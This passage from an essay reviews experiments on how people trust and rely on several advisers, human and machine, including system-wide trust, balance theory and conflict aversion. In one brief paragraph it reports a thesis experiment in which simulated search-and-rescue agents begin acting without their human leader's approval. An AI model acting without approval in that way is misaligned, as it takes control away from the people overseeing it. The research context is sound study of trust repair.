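Letting a person settle each disagreement is worthwhile only if she does better than a simple rule would. In the earlier example of two independent sources that are right 90% and 80% of the time, always following the more accurate one gives the right answer in 69% of their disagreements, so she would have to be right in more than 69% of them.

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants fell well short of that. When a participant and a single AI initially disagreed, the final answer was right in 54% of cases for income, 49% for reoffending and 46% for dating, about as often as a coin toss would be. Someone who always copied the AI would have been right in 70% of all cases, about the same as participants' average for income and better than their median of 64% for dating.

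The next table shows how often participants switched to the AI's answer when their first answer differed from it. Where there were three AIs, it shows how often participants switched to the majority's answer.

| Task | One AI, when right / when wrong | Three AIs agree, when right / when wrong | Two AIs against one, when right / when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 59% / 51% | 90% / 79% | 46% / 40% |
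| Reoffending | 36% / 27% | 54% / 58% | 31% / 25% |
| Dating | 42% / 44% | 59% / 68% | 37% / 35% |

Participants switched to wrong answers nearly as often as to right ones, and sometimes more often. A dissenting AI made them more independent, but hardly any better at telling when the majority was right.

People can be much better at choosing between their own answer and a machine's when they are good at the task. In one condition of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants saw the AI's answer only when it contradicted their own. They switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. They were already good at the task, since their first answers were right 74% of the time even in the cases the AI got wrong. The people best able to choose between themselves and a machine may therefore be those who need its advice least.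 *Do as AI say* offers similar evidence, since physicians with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with the advice they received.

Explanations have done little to change this. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants read an explanation of every prediction and still switched to many wrong answers. Among the intensive care doctors, explained suggestions had no more influence than unexplained ones, and the doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict whether the explanations changed their prescriptions. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians diagnosed most accurately when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI and came with marks on the image, and those who were not experts in the task benefited most. But all the advice in that experiment was correct, so the marks would have raised accuracy even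 if they only made physicians more likely to follow the advice.

A track record should help more, because it bears directly on which party is likely to be right, but merely telling people about one has had mixed results. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave both sources the same accuracy figure, and participants still preferred the one whose reputation suited the task. When Zhong and colleagues gave different figures for different sources, participants no longer preferred humans, but they underused the advice.

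People may also fail to learn from a record they see for themselves. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw how an AI classified patients and how those patients fared with or without a treatment, but they struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. The researchers had not told them whether anyone had validated the system, and suspect that many assumed it made no errors. An explicit warning that the system was experimental might have made the physicians more attentive.

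Training might teach people to read such records, but these experiments offer little evidence that it does. Pearson and colleagues suggest using their findings to train operators who receive information from both humans and machines, but did not test a training programme. Tsuchiya and Baba gave each participant three practice cases with the correct answers, far too few to learn when a 70% accurate AI was likely to be wrong.

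## Whether trust in one party lowers trust in another

A person who has seen one adviser fail usually has to keep working with the others, and her trust in them might rise or fall. One prediction, which this section calls contrast, is that a party's failure raises trust in its rival. For example, a driver whose navigation system sends her down a closed road may put more faith in her passenger's map reading. The opposite prediction, spread, is that the failure lowers trust in every party of the same kind or on the same team. The driver would then start to doubt her parking sensors as well.

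Contrast and spread could both happen in the same car. The two predictions conflict only when they concern the same party, such as a second navigation system. Logic alone can link a trustor's confidence in one forecaster to what the other might say, but experiments are needed to show whether people react by contrast or by spread.

### When each reaction is reasonable

Suppose machines A and B answer yes-or-no questions. 80% of manufacturers are careful and make machines that are wrong 5% of the time, while the other 20% are careless and make machines that are wrong 40% of the time. The machines' errors are otherwise independent. At first the trustor should expect B to be right 88% of the time. The table shows how that figure should change.

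| What she learns | Same manufacturer | Unrelated manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 88% | 88% |
| A was wrong | 72% | 88% |
| A was wrong and B was right | 75% | 90% |

If one company made both machines, A's mistake raises the probability that the company is careless from 20% to 67%. Trust in B should then fall, even if B correctly answered the question that A got wrong. If the manufacturers are unrelated, A's mistake is no evidence about B. Trust in B should then rise only when B answers correctly, and one correct answer adds just two points.

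Reliance can shift much further than trust. If A and B have unrelated manufacturers, A's mistake lowers the trustor's expectation of A to 72%. She should therefore side with B the next time they disagree, provided both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An observer might think she now trusts B more, although only her trust in A has changed.

### Balance theory

The psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory gives a different reason to expect both contrast and spread. It describes the attitudes between three parties, marking each attitude plus if it is favourable and minus if it is unfavourable. The three attitudes form a triangle, which is balanced when the product of their signs is positive. According to the theory, people find unbalanced triangles uncomfortable and tend to change an attitude until the triangle balances.

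Let the three parties be a trustor, A and B:

| The trustor's attitudes | A and B are friendly (+) | A and B are hostile (−) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts both | Balanced | Unbalanced |
| Trusts one, distrusts the other | Unbalanced | Balanced |
| Distrusts both | Balanced | Unbalanced |

If A and B are hostile and the trustor trusts both, the product of the three signs is (+)(+)(−), which is negative. If she turns against B, it becomes (+)(−)(−), which is positive. The theory therefore predicts that trusting one party lowers trust in its enemies and raises trust in its friends. It also predicts, oddly, that a person who distrusts two enemies will start to trust one of them.

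The theory does not represent indifference or the strength of an attitude. It also does not predict which attitude will change. Someone who trusts two enemies could restore balance by distrusting one of them or by deciding that they are not really hostile. At Überlingen, the controller and TCAS gave incompatible instructions but were not enemies, so a crew that understood this could have kept trusting both without imbalance.

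### Robots that take sides

Sakamoto (2008), in *A Study on Interaction Design for Humanoid Robots as a Communication Medium*, tested whether a robot could change what two people thought of each other. Pairs of students talked with a humanoid robot that asked 12 questions about their likes and dislikes and then gave its own view. It mostly agreed with both students in some pairs, mostly disagreed with both in others, and favoured one student over the other in the rest. Sakamoto analysed the answers of 46 of the 50 students who took part.

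The robot's behaviour strongly affected what students thought of it. When asked how well its opinions matched theirs, students it supported gave an average rating of 4.17 on a five-point scale, while students it opposed gave 1.55. The students' ratings of each other also followed balance theory. On all six questions, including how likeable the other student was, ratings differed significantly between pairs the robot treated alike and pairs it treated unequally. In a pilot where 12 students each spoke to the robot separately, there was no significant difference in how they rated each other.

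Two features of the procedure make the result harder to interpret. Before rating each other, the students told the experimenter what they thought of the robot, within earshot of each other. They may have warmed to somebody who had just agreed with them, as people do when no robot is involved. Halfway through the unequal conversations, the robot turned towards the student it agreed with, moved closer and ignored the other student from then on, so exclusion may have contributed to the result as well as disagreement.

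A more recent pair of experiments supports balance theory for one robot but not for another. *New study shows that a robot’s feedback can shape human relationships* (Dolan, 2025) describes work by Ting-Han Lin and colleagues in which pairs of strangers answered personal questions, first separately and then jointly, while a robot agreed or disagreed with each of them. One robot looked like a lamp and could only nod or shake its head. The 150 people who met it felt closer to their partners when it treated both alike, and closest when it disagreed with both. The other robot looked human, spoke, and grew harsher as it disagreed. Its tone mattered most to the 172 people who met it. They felt closer to their partners after praise and more distant after criticism, whether or not the robot treated both equally.

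These experiments are weak evidence about reliance, because they measured liking and closeness between people. Lin and colleagues also examined the pairs' joint decisions and found that the robot's feedback had no significant effect on them. Partners drew on each other's ideas fairly evenly even when the robot had sided with one of them. Balance theory may describe how a conflict between machines would affect people's feelings about the machines, but it is not a sound basis for inferring which machine's instructions people will follow.

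### One faulty aid among several

Better evidence about reliance comes from experiments in which people use several automated aids and one is faulty. Researchers distinguish component-specific trust, where people judge each aid by its own performance, from system-wide trust, where they judge the aids as a group.

In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice asked people to fly a simulated drone while checking two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own aid, which was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, depending on the condition, and participants could ignore its advice. In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016), Rice, Winter and colleagues report that one unreliable aid reduced trust in the reliable one, a pattern they call system-wide trust. They note that the sample was small and that the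 faulty aid made up half of the system.

Adding more good aids did not remove the effect. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) used four gauges, with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but how often participants agreed with each aid was still largely consistent with system-wide trust theory.

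Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, each with its own aid. Seven aids were perfect and one was right 70% of the time, either raising false alarms or missing real faults. The study measured whether people acted on an aid's alarms and whether they left a gauge alone while its aid was silent. Both kinds of error affected how people treated the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect on both measures. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) used a similar design and also found that false alarms had a larger effect on how people treated the other aids, but the two papers overlap so much that they may not be independent evidence.

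Even a slight spread of distrust can do more harm than the original fault. Suppose each of the eight aids makes one recommendation per round. A person who accepts all of them makes 0.3 mistakes a round on average, all caused by the faulty aid. If she instead overrules each of the seven perfect aids 5% of the time, she makes 0.35 mistakes a round with those seven alone, so she is worse off even if she avoids every mistake the faulty aid would have caused.

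A suspicion that the aids share a manufacturer could justify some spread of distrust at first, but that spread should not last. In the earlier example, A's mistake lowers the trustor's expectation of B to 72%, and five correct answers in a row from B raise it back to 89%. Participants whose other aids never made a mistake had good reason to start judging each aid separately.

Researchers have had trouble getting people to judge each component of a system separately. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes an experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw in which participants received feedback on the performance of every component. They no longer trusted all the components equally, but the unreliable one still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. Kluck and colleagues gave half their participants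 four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and the other half four similar drones. Trust spread from one drone to the others just as much in both groups.

Some older studies did find that people trusted each component separately. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed, and found that trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others. Lopez and colleagues note that this work took place over several days, whereas most later participants used their systems for about an hour. The later experiments also tended to impose time pressure or a second task. Judging eight aids separately takes attention, so a busy person may form one opinion of them all. Nobody has yet varied experience and workload together to find out which matters more.

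A loss of trust in one device can also spread to others that a person has never seen in action. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Everyone then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens, from −3 for extreme distrust to +3 for extreme trust. In a second study, 120 people imagined a rental car, in some cases with a faulty low-fuel light, and rated devices such as its cruise control and brakes. Rice and colleagues report that in both studies, people who read about the fault also trusted the other devices less. Of the personal characteristics they examined, only the strength of people's negative feelings when automated devices failed predicted how much less. It accounted for 21% of the variation in the flight study and 18% in the car study.

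A passenger who sees the oxygen masks fall for no reason has learned something about how the airline maintains its aircraft, so she may have reason to trust the other devices less, though Rice and colleagues call this loss of trust an effect that people "succumb to". A driver can learn the same about a rental company from a faulty device in its car. Unlike participants in the gauge experiments, neither has seen a record of the other devices working.

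### When the other parts gained trust

Lopez and colleagues tried to stop trust from spreading by giving each part of a system its own voice. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house. The students could use sliders or delegate a room to an automated assistant. For half of them, one assistant with one voice controlled all four rooms, while for the others each room had an assistant with its own name and voice. Every room worked perfectly for 12 trials. In the next 48, the living room's automation failed 40% of the time. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 at the end of each stage:

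| Room | One voice, before and after | Four voices, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47, then 21 | 45, then 24 |
| Bedroom | 45, then 68 | 46, then 42 |
| Kitchen | 46, then 65 | 45, then 43 |
| Dining room | 46, then 63 | 44, then 41 |

With four voices, students lost trust only in the living room, as the researchers had hoped. With one voice, they lost trust in the living room and gained it in the other rooms. Lopez and colleagues call this system-wide trust because a fault in one room coincided with changes in all four. But trust in the other rooms rose, which looks much more like contrast than like distrust spreading. Lopez and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Ross that also found that people trusted a reliable machine more once it had an unreliable partner.

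Another possible explanation is that trust grew because students saw the good rooms go on working. It averaged only about 45 after 12 faultless trials, so it had room to grow. Students with four voices saw the same rooms working and their trust did not grow, but they delegated the good rooms in about 35% of later trials, compared with about 51% for students with one voice, and so had fewer successes to learn from. Lopez and colleagues rule out this explanation because the number of voices had no significant effect on use, but a difference of that size could still have affected trust. A group whose lights never failed would have helped to show whether trust grew for this reason.

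The task was also very easy. Students had no time limit and no penalty for mistakes, and they rated their confidence in doing the job by hand at more than 90 out of 100. So they could judge each room separately, which the drone operators with several gauges may not have been able to do.

### Teams with more than one human or machine

People in a team can come to distrust a machine after hearing about a failure they did not see. Researchers know much less about this than about how distrust of one machine spreads to others. The National Academies present a model of trust between two agents and acknowledge that it omits larger groups and how distrust spreads through reputation. *Addressing the Spread of Trust and Distrust in Distributed Human-AI Teaming Constellations* argues that researchers have neglected how trust spreads within teams of humans and AIs and between linked teams. It proposes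 five research questions but reports no experiment.

*Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes an experiment in which thirty people each led a simulated search-and-rescue mission with two artificial agents. One agent roamed freely and the other was under the person's direct control. About a third of the way through, the agents began to act without the person's approval. In one group, an agent then promised to do better. In the other, it made the same promise, reduced its own autonomy and offered to let the person restrict its cooperation with the other agent.

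Kroon measured trust at three points and found no significant difference between the two groups. With thirty participants in total, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, so the extra concession may still have some value. The experiment compared two ways of repairing trust, and every participant experienced the same breach, so it could not show whether one agent's misconduct lowers trust in an agent that has done nothing wrong. Testing that would require one group in which only one agent misbehaves and another in which neither does.

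Such an experiment would also have to measure distrust separately from trust, as the National Academies advocate, instead of treating the two as ends of one scale. If trust in a second machine falls from 70 to 50 out of 100, people may have become wary of it or may merely have stopped assuming it works. A wary person will check everything the machine does, while someone with no firm opinion may still be willing to learn from its record.

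### Vague agreement and precise disagreement

People can also lose trust in two parties because they contradict each other, even before anyone knows which is wrong. Michael Smithson, the psychologist who devised the game between military machines, found that people place more trust in vague sources that agree than in precise sources that disagree, which he calls conflict aversion. For example, two surveyors might both say that a roof will last between 10 and 20 years, or one might say 10 years and the other 20. The owner learns the same range either way, but she is likely to trust the first pair more.

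She has some reason to, because at least one of the precise surveyors must be wrong, while both vague surveyors may be right. An earlier calculation showed that an unresolved disagreement should lower a trustor's confidence in any source whose reliability she is unsure of. But the vague surveyors avoided contradiction only by claiming less. If people reward this, advisers can protect their reputations by giving less useful advice. For example, an advisory for the Tupolev's crew only to leave their altitude would have been consistent with the controller's instruction, but it would not have specified whether to climb or descend.

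When two rivals contradict each other, conflict aversion implies that trust in both will fall, whereas balance theory implies that people will come to trust one and distrust the other. Smithson's findings concern human sources, and his suggestion that people will react the same way to machines is a conjecture. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which some people who consulted several AIs complained that the AIs' disagreements were confusing. The experiment recorded participants' predictions but not how much they trusted each AI.

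### After one member is distrusted

The evidence for spread is strongest among similar automated aids that a busy person uses for a short time. People seem more likely to form separate levels of trust in each component when they have days of experience or an easy task. Contrast has much less support, and its clearest example, from the simulated house, may partly reflect growing familiarity with the lights. All these experiments used several machines, so none shows whether a crew that loses trust in a machine will trust a human controller more, or whether a crew that comes to rely on TCAS will trust controllers less on later flights. In the convoy experiment with students, perceived risk was linked to trust in the human adviser but not in the map, which suggests that trust in the two can change separately.

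A team that has lost trust in one machine should therefore first find out why it failed. If the cause could affect other machines, people are right to trust those less until someone has checked them. If it could not, the team should explain this to people and show them each machine's results separately, though feedback alone may not be enough. This matters especially for a team that plans to work around the distrusted member and wants only enough trust to do its task.

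Separate names and voices could mislead people about whether a fault in one part of a system affects the others. In the simulated house, the living room's fault was confined to the living room. But if four assistants with different voices all ran on one language model, or took their readings from one sensor, a mistake by one would be a good reason to doubt the others, and the different voices would make people less likely to doubt them. Designers should give parts of a system separate identities only when the parts can fail separately.

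A team should also be careful about trusting whoever takes over the distrusted member's work. People will rely on the replacement more because there is nobody else, and the contrast with the distrusted member could make the replacement seem better than it is.

Balance theory suggests that one person's distrust of a machine could also spread through a team or split it. Suppose Ann, Ben, Carla and a machine all work well together until Ann comes to distrust the machine. The triangle linking Ann, Ben and the machine is now unbalanced, and so is the one linking Ann, Carla and the machine. Ann can restore balance by trusting the machine again. Otherwise, at least two attitudes have to change. Ben and Carla may both turn against the machine, or Ann may fall out with both of them. No experiment here followed a team long enough to see whether this happens, but a manager who hears one person complain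 about a machine would do well to ask whether that person's colleagues share the complaint.
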